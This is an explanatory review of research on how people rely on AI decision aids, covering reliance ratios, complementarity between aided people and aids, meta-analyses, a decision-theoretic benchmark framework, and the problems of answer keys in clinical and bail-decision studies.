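### When the person and the aid already agree

The two ratios and accuracy after initial disagreement leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice. Von Felten and colleagues explain that nobody can tell then whether the person relied on the aid or simply held the same opinion. This excludes 12 of Ana's 20 cases and 17 of Ben's 20.

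Agreement can still influence people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. On one type of question, the team agreed on a guess, saw both AIs' guesses with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The first guess was right 42.8% of the time and the final answer 81.7%.

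Teams that started out wrong failed to adopt a right answer from an AI only 3.9% of the time. But when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other AI was right, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Agreement from one AI seems to have made teams less likely to accept the other's correction.

With a single aid, the same effect would not show up in the eight patterns, because a person who feels confirmed keeps her answer. Researchers can detect some of it by asking people how confident they are before and after they see the advice.

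### Ratios that rest on few cases

Relative self-reliance uses only cases where the aid is wrong and the person was right at first. If the aid is wrong on four of 20 cases and a person's first answers are right on 60% of those, the ratio rests on two or three cases, and one decision can move it by 50 or 33 percentage points. The ratio is undefined for a person with no such cases.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, make this objection to all rates that cover only some of the cases, since smaller samples give wider confidence intervals. They propose measures that compare the odds of two patterns across all cases. One compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they accepted the correction. This avoids the small denominator, but the result still depends on the same few decisions, so it is not much more certain.

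Researchers can also show people more wrong advice than the models would normally give. Von Felten and colleagues gave each participant 30 right and 30 wrong recommendations from each of two models, partly so that they could calculate meaningful ratios. The models had been right 82% and 73% of the time on test data, so participants saw much less accurate advice than usual and may have learned to trust it less.

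### Does answering first change the result?

All these measures except the split score need an answer-first design. Gor and colleagues argue that this design isolates the advice's causal effect because it compares the same team's answers before and after the advice.

That claim is a little too strong, because people who answer twice also get a second look at the case. Gor and colleagues' teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither they nor the AIs had it at first. In a study of spinal X-rays, described below, clinicians changed their answer 69 times. In 26 of those changes, they abandoned an answer that matched the aid's, so they were not following its recommendation. A second look, or something else on the screen, may have prompted these changes. A control group that answers twice without advice would show how many changes happen anyway.

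Anchoring, the tendency to cling to a first answer, would have the opposite effect, making an answer-first study underestimate how much right advice people accept in ordinary use. The advice-at-once design avoids this and is closer to many real decisions, but it gives no ratios for individuals.

There is little evidence on the size of the anchoring effect. In a study of knee scans, described below, clinicians accepted only 46 of the 284 correct recommendations that contradicted a wrong first diagnosis. Anchoring could explain this result, but so could well-founded confidence in their own reading or distrust of the aid, and the study had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start. The physical-exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues compared the two orders and found similar scores, but the ratios can differ even when scores are similar, as with Ana and Ben.

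### When the aided person outscores both parties

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses the eight patterns to work out when an aided person scores higher than either the person or the aid would alone. Campagner and colleagues call this synergy, and others call it complementarity.

Suppose first that people never abandon an answer that the aid shares. The final score then depends only on how they settle disagreements, and they outscore both parties exactly when two conditions hold:

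right answers kept against wrong advice > wrong answers kept against right advice

wrong answers corrected by right advice > right answers lost to wrong advice

A person who meets the first condition scores higher than the aid, and one who meets the second scores higher than she did unaided. Ana meets the second because she corrected four wrong answers and gave up only one right one, which raised her score from 12 to 15. She fails the first because she kept two wrong answers and only one right one against the aid's advice, which left her one case below the aid's 16.

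People sometimes abandon a shared answer, which helps if it was wrong and hurts if it was right. The general theorem accounts for this by subtracting the shared wrong answers that people abandoned from the shared right answers they abandoned, and requiring the margin in both conditions to exceed the difference. Because the theorem only tallies decisions, it holds in any two-option data set. It shows where a team gained or lost decisions but doesn't explain why.

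Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi applied it to seven answer-first studies of clinicians. Five used a simulated aid, while the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used a real one. The percentages below come from the published pattern counts.

| Study | Decisions | Clinicians alone | Aid alone | Aided clinicians | Relative reliance on the aid | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 1,548 | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 16% | 91% |
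| Heart traces | 840 | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 41% | 86% |
| Spinal X-rays | 288 | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 81% | 90% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 5,149 | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy: small-bowel lesions | 4,480 | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 4,336 | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 10,580 | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 77% | 64% |

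Aided clinicians beat their unaided score in all seven studies. They also beat the aid in the studies of spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. The X-ray study has by far the largest gain but the fewest decisions. In the small-bowel study, the clinicians fell short of the aid by only 21 decisions out of 4,480, so a slightly different sample might have put them ahead.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi explain the four failures by a "dominance trap", in which a much better aid discourages people from correcting it. Their counts fit this poorly, because clinicians in those four studies usually resisted the aid's errors. Those who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time. But clinicians seldom accepted the aid's corrections, switching only 16% to 41% of the time when they started out wrong and the advice was right.

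A simpler explanation is that people find it harder to outscore an aid that is more accurate than they are, because the aid is right in most of the cases where they disagree with it. In all four failures the aid alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and in all three successes it was less accurate.

### Why appropriate reliance and a high score can come apart

Many researchers expect people who rely on an aid appropriately to score higher than either they or the aid would alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi define appropriate reliance as accepting right advice more than half the time after a wrong first answer, and rejecting wrong advice more than half the time after a right first answer. They prove that appropriate reliance in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for outscoring both the unaided person and the aid, although it is sufficient under certain additional conditions.

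The colitis study shows that people need not accept most of an aid's corrections to do better with it than either would alone. Clinicians there accepted only 34% of the right advice that contradicted their wrong first answers, and still scored higher than both the aid alone and their own unaided score.

A person can accept most of an aid's correct advice, reject all of its wrong advice, and still do worse than if she had always followed it. Suppose she disagrees with the aid in ten cases, and the aid is right in eight of them while she is right in the other two. She accepts five of the eight corrections (62.5%) and keeps both of her own right answers (100%). She gets seven of the ten cases right, but would have gotten eight right by always following the aid.

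The ratios alone cannot predict whether clinicians will outscore their aid, because that also depends on how often each is right when they disagree. Both ratios were higher in the bleeding-risk study than in the colitis study (37% against 34%, and 85% against 78%), yet only the colitis group outscored its aid. In the bleeding-risk study, the aid was right in 68% of the disagreements, while the clinicians' final answers were right in 52%. In the colitis study, the aid was right in 45% of the disagreements and the clinicians' first answers were right in the other 55%, so the clinicians beat both with final answers that were right in 58%.

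If the bleeding-risk group had faced the colitis group's disagreements and kept its own two ratios, it would have resolved about 63% of them correctly and clearly outperformed both parties.

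## What the aided score is compared with

Ana decided 15 of 20 cases correctly with the aid. Alone she got 12 right, and the aid alone got 16 right, so she did better with the aid than without it but worse than the aid by itself. Researchers compare aided scores with four standards, each to answer a different question.

| Standard | In Ana's case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person unaided | 12 | Does the aid help her? |
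| The aid alone | 16 | Does she improve on the aid's advice? |
| The better of the two | 16 | Does the combination beat both parties working alone? |
| The best attainable from both | 18 at most | How much better could she have used the two answers? |

Ana and the aid were both wrong at first on two cases, and at least one of them was right on the other 18. To score 18, she would have had to choose the correct answer in all eight disagreements.

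In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) accept comparing aided people with unaided people where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In other cases, they argue that most people assume the combination should outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, because otherwise one could use whichever performs better alone.

Beating the aid differs from beating the better of the aid and the unaided person only when the person is more accurate than the aid. A doctor who scores 85% alone and 82% with a 75% accurate aid has beaten the aid, although its advice lowered her accuracy. If complementarity is defined as outscoring the aid, her result counts as a success.

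### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect size was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation of the results, with a small correction for sample size. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

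People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger, 0.27, in tasks where people chose among fixed options, which accounted for about 85% of the effect sizes. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

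One experiment in the collection shows both outcomes. It used the same interface and an equally accurate AI in each of several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If people and the AI made errors independently, exactly one of them would be right on about 48% of the hotel reviews and 36% of the birds. Assuming that people kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with it, they must have chosen correctly on about 60% of those reviews and 86% of those birds. Always going with whichever was more accurate on the task overall would have been correct on 69% and 61%. The hotel participants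 therefore needed somewhat more accurate choices to beat that strategy, but most of the difference between the two results comes from how much less accurately they chose than the bird participants.

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for papers, extract the results, and repeat the process as new papers appear.

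| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The last figure for 2026 comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. More than nine in ten of the comparisons therefore show whether the AI helped people, but not whether the AI would have done better alone. The experiments that did test the AI alone may differ from the rest in other ways.

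Some of the 2026 figures may be unreliable. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, a pattern that can arise when disappointing small studies go unpublished. Excluding the outlying experiments reduces the shortfall against the better party from 0.35 to 0.20, though it remains significant. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. The averages in both analyses also predict little about any particular aid, because they mix scores with other outcomes, such as the quality of a text, and because more than 90% of the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

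The earlier analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, but in the later one, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone. Larger gains do not necessarily mean that people judged the advice better, as the used-car experiment showed.

Individual studies with language models as advisers fit the averages. In the used-car experiment, even people with the fullest display scored well below the model. In Xu and colleagues' study, participants who saw the model's suggestions scored higher than both unaided people and the model, but their lead over the model was only 0.6 points on 122 questions, which is too small to distinguish from luck.

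### The best attainable score

A person who scores below the better party may have used good information badly, or there may have been little to gain from combining the two answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these possibilities by comparing the person with a hypothetical ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's own answer and the aid's answer, and must choose one of the two answers. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each party is right on cases like this one, but not the correct answer to this one.

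Suppose that Ana's cases are scans. Five of her eight disagreements with the aid concern sharp scans, and the aid is right in all five. The other three concern blurred scans, where the aid is right once and Ana twice. If these rates hold in general, the framework gives four quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Score from always using the better party's answer | 16 |
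| Rational benchmark | Score from choosing the likelier answer on each kind of case | 17 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Best score for someone who takes the aid's answer as often as Ana does | 17 |
| Actual score | Ana's final decisions | 15 |

The baseline is the same as the score of the better party, Ana or the aid. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker, who takes the aid's answer on the five sharp scans and Ana's on the three blurred ones. The decision-maker gets seven of these eight disagreements right, plus the ten cases that Ana and the aid both got right. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark, one case here, is the most that combining the two answers could be expected to add.

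The mis-reliant benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must take the aid's answer in as many disagreements as the real person did. She ranks the disagreements by how much more likely the aid is to be right than the human, and takes the aid's answer in the top-ranked ones. Ana took the aid's answer in five of eight disagreements. The ideal decision-maker would also do so in five without the restriction, so the restriction does not lower the benchmark.

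Guo and colleagues then divide the real person's loss into two parts:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) ÷ (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the aid too much or too little, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong cases. Ana's reliance loss is 0 and her discrimination loss is 2, which means she lost twice as much as an ideal combination could have added. Someone who took the aid's answer on only two of the sharp scans would score 14. That person would have a discrimination loss of 0 and a reliance loss of 3, because they followed the aid on suitable cases but far too rarely.

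Ana would benefit from learning that the aid performs poorly on blurred scans, while the other person would benefit more from learning how accurate the aid is overall.

Guo and colleagues also define over-reliance differently from the researchers in the previous section. A person over-relies if she takes the aid's answer in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would. By this definition Ana does not over-rely, although by Schemmer and colleagues' definition she over-relied in one of two cases. Guo and colleagues measure the loss in points because following the aid too often or too rarely does not always lower the expected score. If the person and the aid are equally likely to be right in every disagreement, every rate of following gives the same expected score.

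### Estimating the benchmark

Ana's benchmark was easy to calculate because her scans came in two kinds with known rates. In a real study, researchers have to estimate how often each party is right on each kind of case. If many cases look alike to the decision-maker, they can count how often each party was right on them. But if every case is a different text or profile, the data may hold only one result for each. Treating those results as the true rates is a form of overfitting, because it lets the ideal decision-maker know every answer in advance.

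Overfitting would raise Ana's benchmark from 17 to 18, a score she could reach only by picking the right side every time. The ideal number of disagreements in which she takes the aid's answer would also rise, from five to six. Her reliance loss would become 0.5, so she would seem to follow the aid too little, even though her decisions had not changed.

Guo and colleagues therefore use the overfitted figure as an upper estimate and also calculate a lower one. For the lower estimate, a clustering algorithm sorts similar cases into groups, and the ideal decision-maker relies on the more accurate party in each group. Smaller groups capture more detail but bring back the overfitting. The researchers choose the number of groups by checking how well the result holds up on data the algorithm has not used. They also repeat the calculations on random samples of the decisions to see how much the figures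 vary.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. Their main results use the upper estimate, but they report that the lower one led to the same conclusions.

In the first, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. *Beyond AI advice* reports that unaided participants were right on 51% of the reviews and the aid on 87%. Of the several displays Lai and Tan ranked, the one that stated the aid's accuracy improved people's decisions the most. Guo and colleagues found that, with every display they examined, people scored below the aid alone, and that the benchmark was only slightly above the aid's own accuracy. Even an ideal decision-maker could hardly have achieved complementarity, so the experiment was a poor test of it.

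Even that slight advantage may be partly illusory. Coin flips would be right on about half of the 13% of reviews that the aid got wrong, so an overfitted benchmark would show a possible gain of 6.5 points from adding coin flips to the aid. No one could achieve that gain, because no one can know in advance which flips will be right.

The framework helps explain the ranking of the displays. Participants who saw the aid's accuracy scored higher than those who saw its prediction with a heatmap marking the words behind it, because they were better at choosing when to follow the aid. Their discrimination loss was smaller, while reliance loss was about the same in both groups.

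Bansal and colleagues (2021) used an aid about as accurate as the participants, so that neither baseline was much higher than the other. In the part of the study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. With the aid, they scored higher than they did without it and higher than the aid did alone, but explanations of the aid's answers did not improve scores significantly. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations raised scores when the aid was right and lowered them when it was wrong.

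Guo and colleagues agree that participants took the aid's answer too often, but found that this lowered their scores only slightly. The mis-reliant benchmark was close to the rational benchmark, while actual scores were far below both. Most of the loss came from following the aid on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the aid less would therefore have helped little, and participants needed explanations that showed where the aid was likely to fail. The size of this loss is less certain than its source, since the upper estimate counts some errors that no one could have foreseen.

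The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), compared the answer-first and advice-at-once designs. Participants predicted whether offenders would be arrested again, and accuracy did not clearly differ between the designs. The two groups had different baselines and benchmarks, and Guo and colleagues found that the answer-first group came closer to its own. It had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right rate of following the advice without helping them pick the right cases to follow it in. The framework requires an unaided answer for every case. The answer-first group supplied its own, but people who see the advice at once give none, so their unaided answers have to come from elsewhere. For the hotel reviews, they came from a separate group that judged without advice. Part of the difference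 between the two designs may therefore come from how their benchmarks were estimated.

The framework is also limited in all three reanalyses because its ideal decision-maker can choose only between the person's first answer and the aid's. A real person may choose a third answer to a multiple-choice question, or a number between the two estimates.

### Shared errors and the room for improvement

The gap between the best attainable score and the better party's score depends on how often the person and the aid make the same mistakes. The table shows the largest possible gain from combining their answers when each is right on 75% of two-option cases. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are independent, and 1 means that they always err together.

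| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 18.75 points |
| 0.4 | 13.75% | 11.25 points |
| 0.8 | 21.25% | 3.75 points |

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a correlation threshold above which, they argue, no rule that uses only the two parties' answers and confidence can beat the more accurate party. For two equally accurate parties, the threshold is roughly their accuracy, so two radiologists who are each right on 75% of scans could not gain from any such rule at a correlation of 0.8.

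That conclusion depends on a model of confidence in which two parties with similar errors are usually both guessing when they disagree. The formula is also an approximation for accuracies near 50%. At a correlation of 0.8, the radiologists would still disagree on 7.5% of scans, and they could gain something if their confidence showed who was right. The paper excludes discussion, in which two people may reach an answer that neither had at first.

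### Letting a second person break ties

The standards so far are for a single person who sees the advice and decides. *Beyond AI advice* tests a different method, in which a person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This is a majority vote of two people and the AI in which the second person votes only to break a tie.

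The researchers simulated this procedure with existing answers from people who had worked without advice, rather than running it with live participants. They paired these answers in every possible way and compared the results with the scores of advised people. The procedure scored higher in all ten data sets, which included skin cancer diagnosis, fake videos and the hotel reviews. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

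Advised people were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI contradicted them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI contradicted them and was wrong, they rejected its answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected it only 47% of the time. Per 100 cases, the procedure gained about eight correct decisions from the AI's right answers and lost about four from its wrong ones. The second person often missed the AI's errors partly because the same cases tend to be hard for both people and AI.

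If errors are independent, *p* is the accuracy of each person and *a* is the accuracy of the AI, the score with two possible answers is:

score = *p* × *a* + *p* × (1 − *a*) × *p* + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *p*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With people who are right on 60% of cases, as Ana is alone, and an AI that is right on 80%, the score is 48% + 7.2% + 19.2% = 74.4%. That is slightly below Ana's aided score of 75% and well below the AI's 80%. Rearranging the formula shows when the procedure beats the AI alone:

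(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))² > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

With an 80% accurate AI, both people must be right on more than two-thirds of cases, so the procedure cannot make up for weak human judgment. On the hotel reviews, where people's accuracy was close to chance, some groups that saw the AI's advice with an explanation scored higher than the procedure. Across all 16 comparisons with explained advice, the procedure was more accurate in 11, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three.

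It also needs more labour, because a second person had to decide between about 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the data set, while the advised participants worked alone. Part of the advantage may come from adding a person. Comparing it with two advised people, the second of whom reviews the disputed cases, would show how much comes from keeping the judgements independent. Hospitals could limit the cost by using senior doctors only for the disagreements. In the simulations, a more accurate second person raised scores considerably.

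### Whether complementarity is the right goal

Clinicians using the aid scored higher than both their own unaided score and the aid alone in three of the seven studies described in the previous section, and the meta-analyses suggest that such results are not typical. Researchers could respond by looking for better ways to combine people and AI, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, or by asking whether complementarity should remain the goal.

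Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise four objections to it:

1. No established theory explains how people and AI should combine their answers to achieve it.
2. Researchers can detect it only afterwards, once they know the correct answers, so it cannot tell a doctor what to do with the patient in front of her.
3. It is relative. A person who is right on 52% of cases and an aid that is right on 54% achieve it by reaching 56% together, which may be far too low for the task. An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the combination does worse.
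4. It ignores how large the gain is and what it costs in time, training and supervision.

Much of this criticism applies to any score. A plain count of correct decisions, for example, also needs an answer key, hides differences between groups and leaves out costs. The objection specific to complementarity is that it only ranks three performances, so a poor combination can pass the test and an excellent one can fail it.

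Ferrario and colleagues nevertheless defend complementarity in a smaller role, as one piece of evidence that a decision process is reliable. They consider someone, such as a patient or a judge, who must accept or reject a decision without being able to check it. In their view, this person may reasonably accept the decision if it comes from a process that is usually right. A record of complementarity is evidence in favour of the process because it shows that the human or the aid alone would have made more errors. They would also want other evidence, such as tests on the relevant kinds of patient and monitoring after updates to the aid.

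Complementarity is not necessary either. A person who always follows an AI that makes no errors is perfectly reliable but cannot outscore it. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to require complementarity, because doing so could lead developers to pursue a narrow measure at the expense of the wider process.

To account for costs, they propose a net gain:

net gain = errors avoided compared with the better party − λ × cost

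Here λ (lambda) is the smallest number of avoided errors that an institution would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose that doctors with an aid make three fewer errors per 100 scans than the better party alone, but need ten extra hours. If the hospital requires at least one avoided error for every two hours, λ is 0.5 and the net gain is 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2. The combination achieves complementarity but is not worth the extra time to this hospital. Another hospital could reach the opposite conclusion from the same data, so readers can conclude little from a claim that a combination is efficient unless they know λ.

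Ferrario and colleagues treat the perfect AI as a degenerate case, but some medical systems now outperform people by so much that a similar problem arises in practice. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for a diagnostic system that questions a simulated patient and orders tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

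On the journal cases, the system was right on about 253 and wrong on 51. If a physician's errors were independent of the system's, she would know the right diagnosis in about 18 of the cases it got wrong. Correcting all 18 would raise the score to 89%, but wrongly rejecting 18 of the system's 253 correct diagnoses, or 7%, would cancel the gain. A physician who scored 70% with the system would nearly double her unaided score but still fail the test of complementarity. That is a large improvement if she must make the final decision, but if the system could decide alone, involving her would result in about 40 fewer correct diagnoses.

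The comparison also depends on which people are tested. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or medical teams usually handle cases this hard, and the study did not test them. A specialist who was right on 80% of the cases and made independent errors would be right on about 41 of the system's 51 failures, which leaves far more room for complementarity. On other tasks, the gap between the AI and even ordinary physicians is smaller. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model diagnosed emergency cases correctly or nearly correctly 67% of the time and physicians did so 55% of the time.

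## Where the answer key comes from, and when a sound decision is marked wrong

Ana's score of 15 out of 20 is a good measure of her decisions only if the answer key is right and a good decision on each case would have matched it. A key may contain errors. Even if it has none, a participant may make the best decision her information allows and still miss the right answer.

### Four sources of answer keys

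Most answer keys come from one of four sources.

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Whether police arrested a released defendant again | The record may miss what happened |
| Expert consensus | Three car experts judge whether a price is reasonable | Experts can agree on a wrong answer |
| A stronger test | A biopsy settles whether a spot on a scan is cancer | Doctors rarely order it for patients who seem healthy |
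| Constructed cases | Researchers invent a patient with influenza | The cases may be unlike real ones |

Answer keys are most reliable for simple facts and for cases that researchers construct. If people estimate the number of jellybeans in a picture, researchers can count the jellybeans, and no one's decision changes the number. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ground(less) Truth* that results from such a task carry over best to real decisions that are equally easy to check. Many decisions in courts and hospitals are harder to check.

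Answer keys based on expert judgment are less stable. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that labels from experts and other raters vary with who the raters are, the context they see and the instructions they receive. Adding experts evens out individual mistakes but does not correct mistakes that most of them share.

### When the key records something else

Researchers often want to know something that no record contains, so they use a recorded substitute, called a proxy label. Courts care whether a defendant commits another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested the defendant again. Police never discover some crimes, and they sometimes arrest innocent people. If a participant correctly predicts that a defendant will reoffend but the police never discover the crime, her prediction counts as an error.

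Other proxies have similar gaps. Hospitals have used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of medical need, and employers use managers' reviews as a measure of job performance. A patient who is very ill but has had little access to care will have low costs. If an aid recommends low priority for that patient and a doctor overrides it, the doctor may have judged the need correctly but still be marked wrong under the answer key.

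Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on decisions made with predictive models and found that 66 treated the recorded label as identical to what the decision-maker cared about. Only one of the other six examined errors in the label. Some of the 66 used tasks like counting jellybeans, where the label and the target really are the same, so not all of them have faulty answer keys. The review shows that researchers rarely tested the assumption, but it provides little evidence of how often the assumption was false.

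Proxy labels also affect measures of reliance. Social workers and other professionals have sometimes appeared to under-use an aid because it predicted a proxy rather than the outcome that mattered to them. At the time of the review, no experiment had separated this justified scepticism from a general dislike of algorithms. Both look like under-reliance when researchers score decisions against the proxy.

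Guerdan and colleagues recommend several checks, including the "Oracle Test", in which researchers imagine an aid that predicts the recorded label perfectly and ask what would still worry them about using it. Any remaining worry about a perfect predictor of rearrest, such as uneven policing, concerns the label and not the aid's accuracy. Researchers can also score the same decisions against several proxies, such as any rearrest, rearrest for a violent crime and failure to appear in court. Agreement between the proxies is reassuring, although two measures based on arrests can miss the same offenses.

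### Errors that the key shares with the aid

An unreliable key does the least harm when its errors are unrelated to participants' answers. Suppose a key for two-option cases is wrong on 10% of them at random. A participant who is truly right on 80% of cases will score 74% on average, and one who is right on 60% will score 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the better participant still scores higher on average.

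When the answer key and the aid share errors, scoring against the key can reverse the ranking of participants. For example, an aid's advice might match the key on 16 of 20 cases, with both wrong on two of those 16. A participant who follows all the advice scores 16. A participant who correctly overrides the aid on those two cases and follows it on the rest scores 14, despite making two more correct decisions.

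| | Score by the key | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Follows all the advice | 16 | 14 |
| Overrides the two shared errors | 14 | 16 |

The participant who made better decisions gets the lower score. If researchers tested a new display that persuaded her to follow all the advice, her score would rise by two, but she would make two fewer good decisions.

Errors of this kind are likely when the aid and the key come from the same records. In several of the experiments described earlier, researchers trained a model on part of a data set and took the test cases from the rest. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, residents there face more arrests for the same behaviour. The model learns this pattern and the key contains it too, so a participant who allows for the extra policing will disagree with both.

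A key made by experts can have the same problem if the experts saw the aid's advice before they settled on their answers. Researchers can avoid this by hiding the advice from the experts or by using a test that does not depend on it.

### People whose outcome no one observes

An answer key based on later outcomes also has a gap, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If a judge detains a defendant, no one learns what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers often deal with this by including only defendants whom judges released, as Liu and colleagues did in their experiment on whether defendants would break the terms of release. Every case then has an outcome, but the sample leaves out the people judges thought too dangerous to release, so the score doesn't measure how well participants would decide about them.

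Decisions can also change the outcome used to check them. If a school gives extra tutoring to a pupil whom an aid has flagged as likely to fail, and the pupil passes, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record, even though the tutoring may be why the pupil passed.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare decisions with and without advice despite the missing outcomes. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person without a deposit or require cash bail. The aid, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the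 judge saw this advice.

A decision counted as correct if the judge demanded cash bail from someone who would have misbehaved if released without it, or released someone who would not have misbehaved. A judge could therefore err by demanding bail unnecessarily or by releasing someone who then misbehaved. Researchers can observe the second error directly but not the first.

Random assignment solves part of the problem, as these invented figures show.

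| Per 100 arrested people | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 60 | 57 |
| Released, then misconduct | 15 | 14 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 29 |

Because chance decided who was in which group, about the same number of people in each would have behaved well if released. If that number is 70, the judge demanded unnecessary bail from 10 people without advice and 13 with it. If it is 80, the figures are 20 and 23. Either way, the advice led to three more unnecessary bail decisions. It also led to one fewer release followed by misconduct, so total errors rose by two. The researchers can calculate this change without knowing how many errors the judge made in either group.

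The method works only if the advice affects people's behaviour solely through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, the judge told people their risk scores and this made them more careful.

The analysis covered 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. According to a 2024 preprint of the same paper, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. The advice did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. In several of the laboratory experiments, too, people followed the aid more often without measurably improving their decisions. The trial results are interim, and the full trial could show a difference that the smaller sample missed.

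No group in the trial had its cases decided by the algorithm alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how it would have performed. Even at the most favourable end of that range, the algorithm would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The same was true of Llama 3, an older Meta language model that the researchers gave the same facts about each person.

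### When both options have consequences

The Wisconsin key depends only on what a person would do if released without bail. By that standard, bail is correct for anyone who would commit a crime in that case, even if they would also commit one after paying bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that a good decision depends on what would happen under both options. People then fall into four types, according to whether they would commit a crime under each option.

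| Type | Released without bail | Given cash bail | Correct by the Wisconsin key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No rearrest | No rearrest | Release |
| Preventable | Rearrest | No rearrest | Bail |
| Backlash | No rearrest | Rearrest | Release |
| Hopeless | Rearrest | Rearrest | Bail |

For the last type, bail burdens the person and prevents no rearrest, so it is hard to see why it should count as correct. But no one can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers cannot write an answer key that sorts individuals into these types. They can only estimate how well a set of decisions does on average, and to do so they need stronger assumptions, in particular that they know everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour.

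Imai and colleagues think this assumption is plausible in their Utah trial, which covered 9,855 cases. Judges there decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files. Judges were stricter than the aid, demanding bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the recommendation and in 46.1% when they did.

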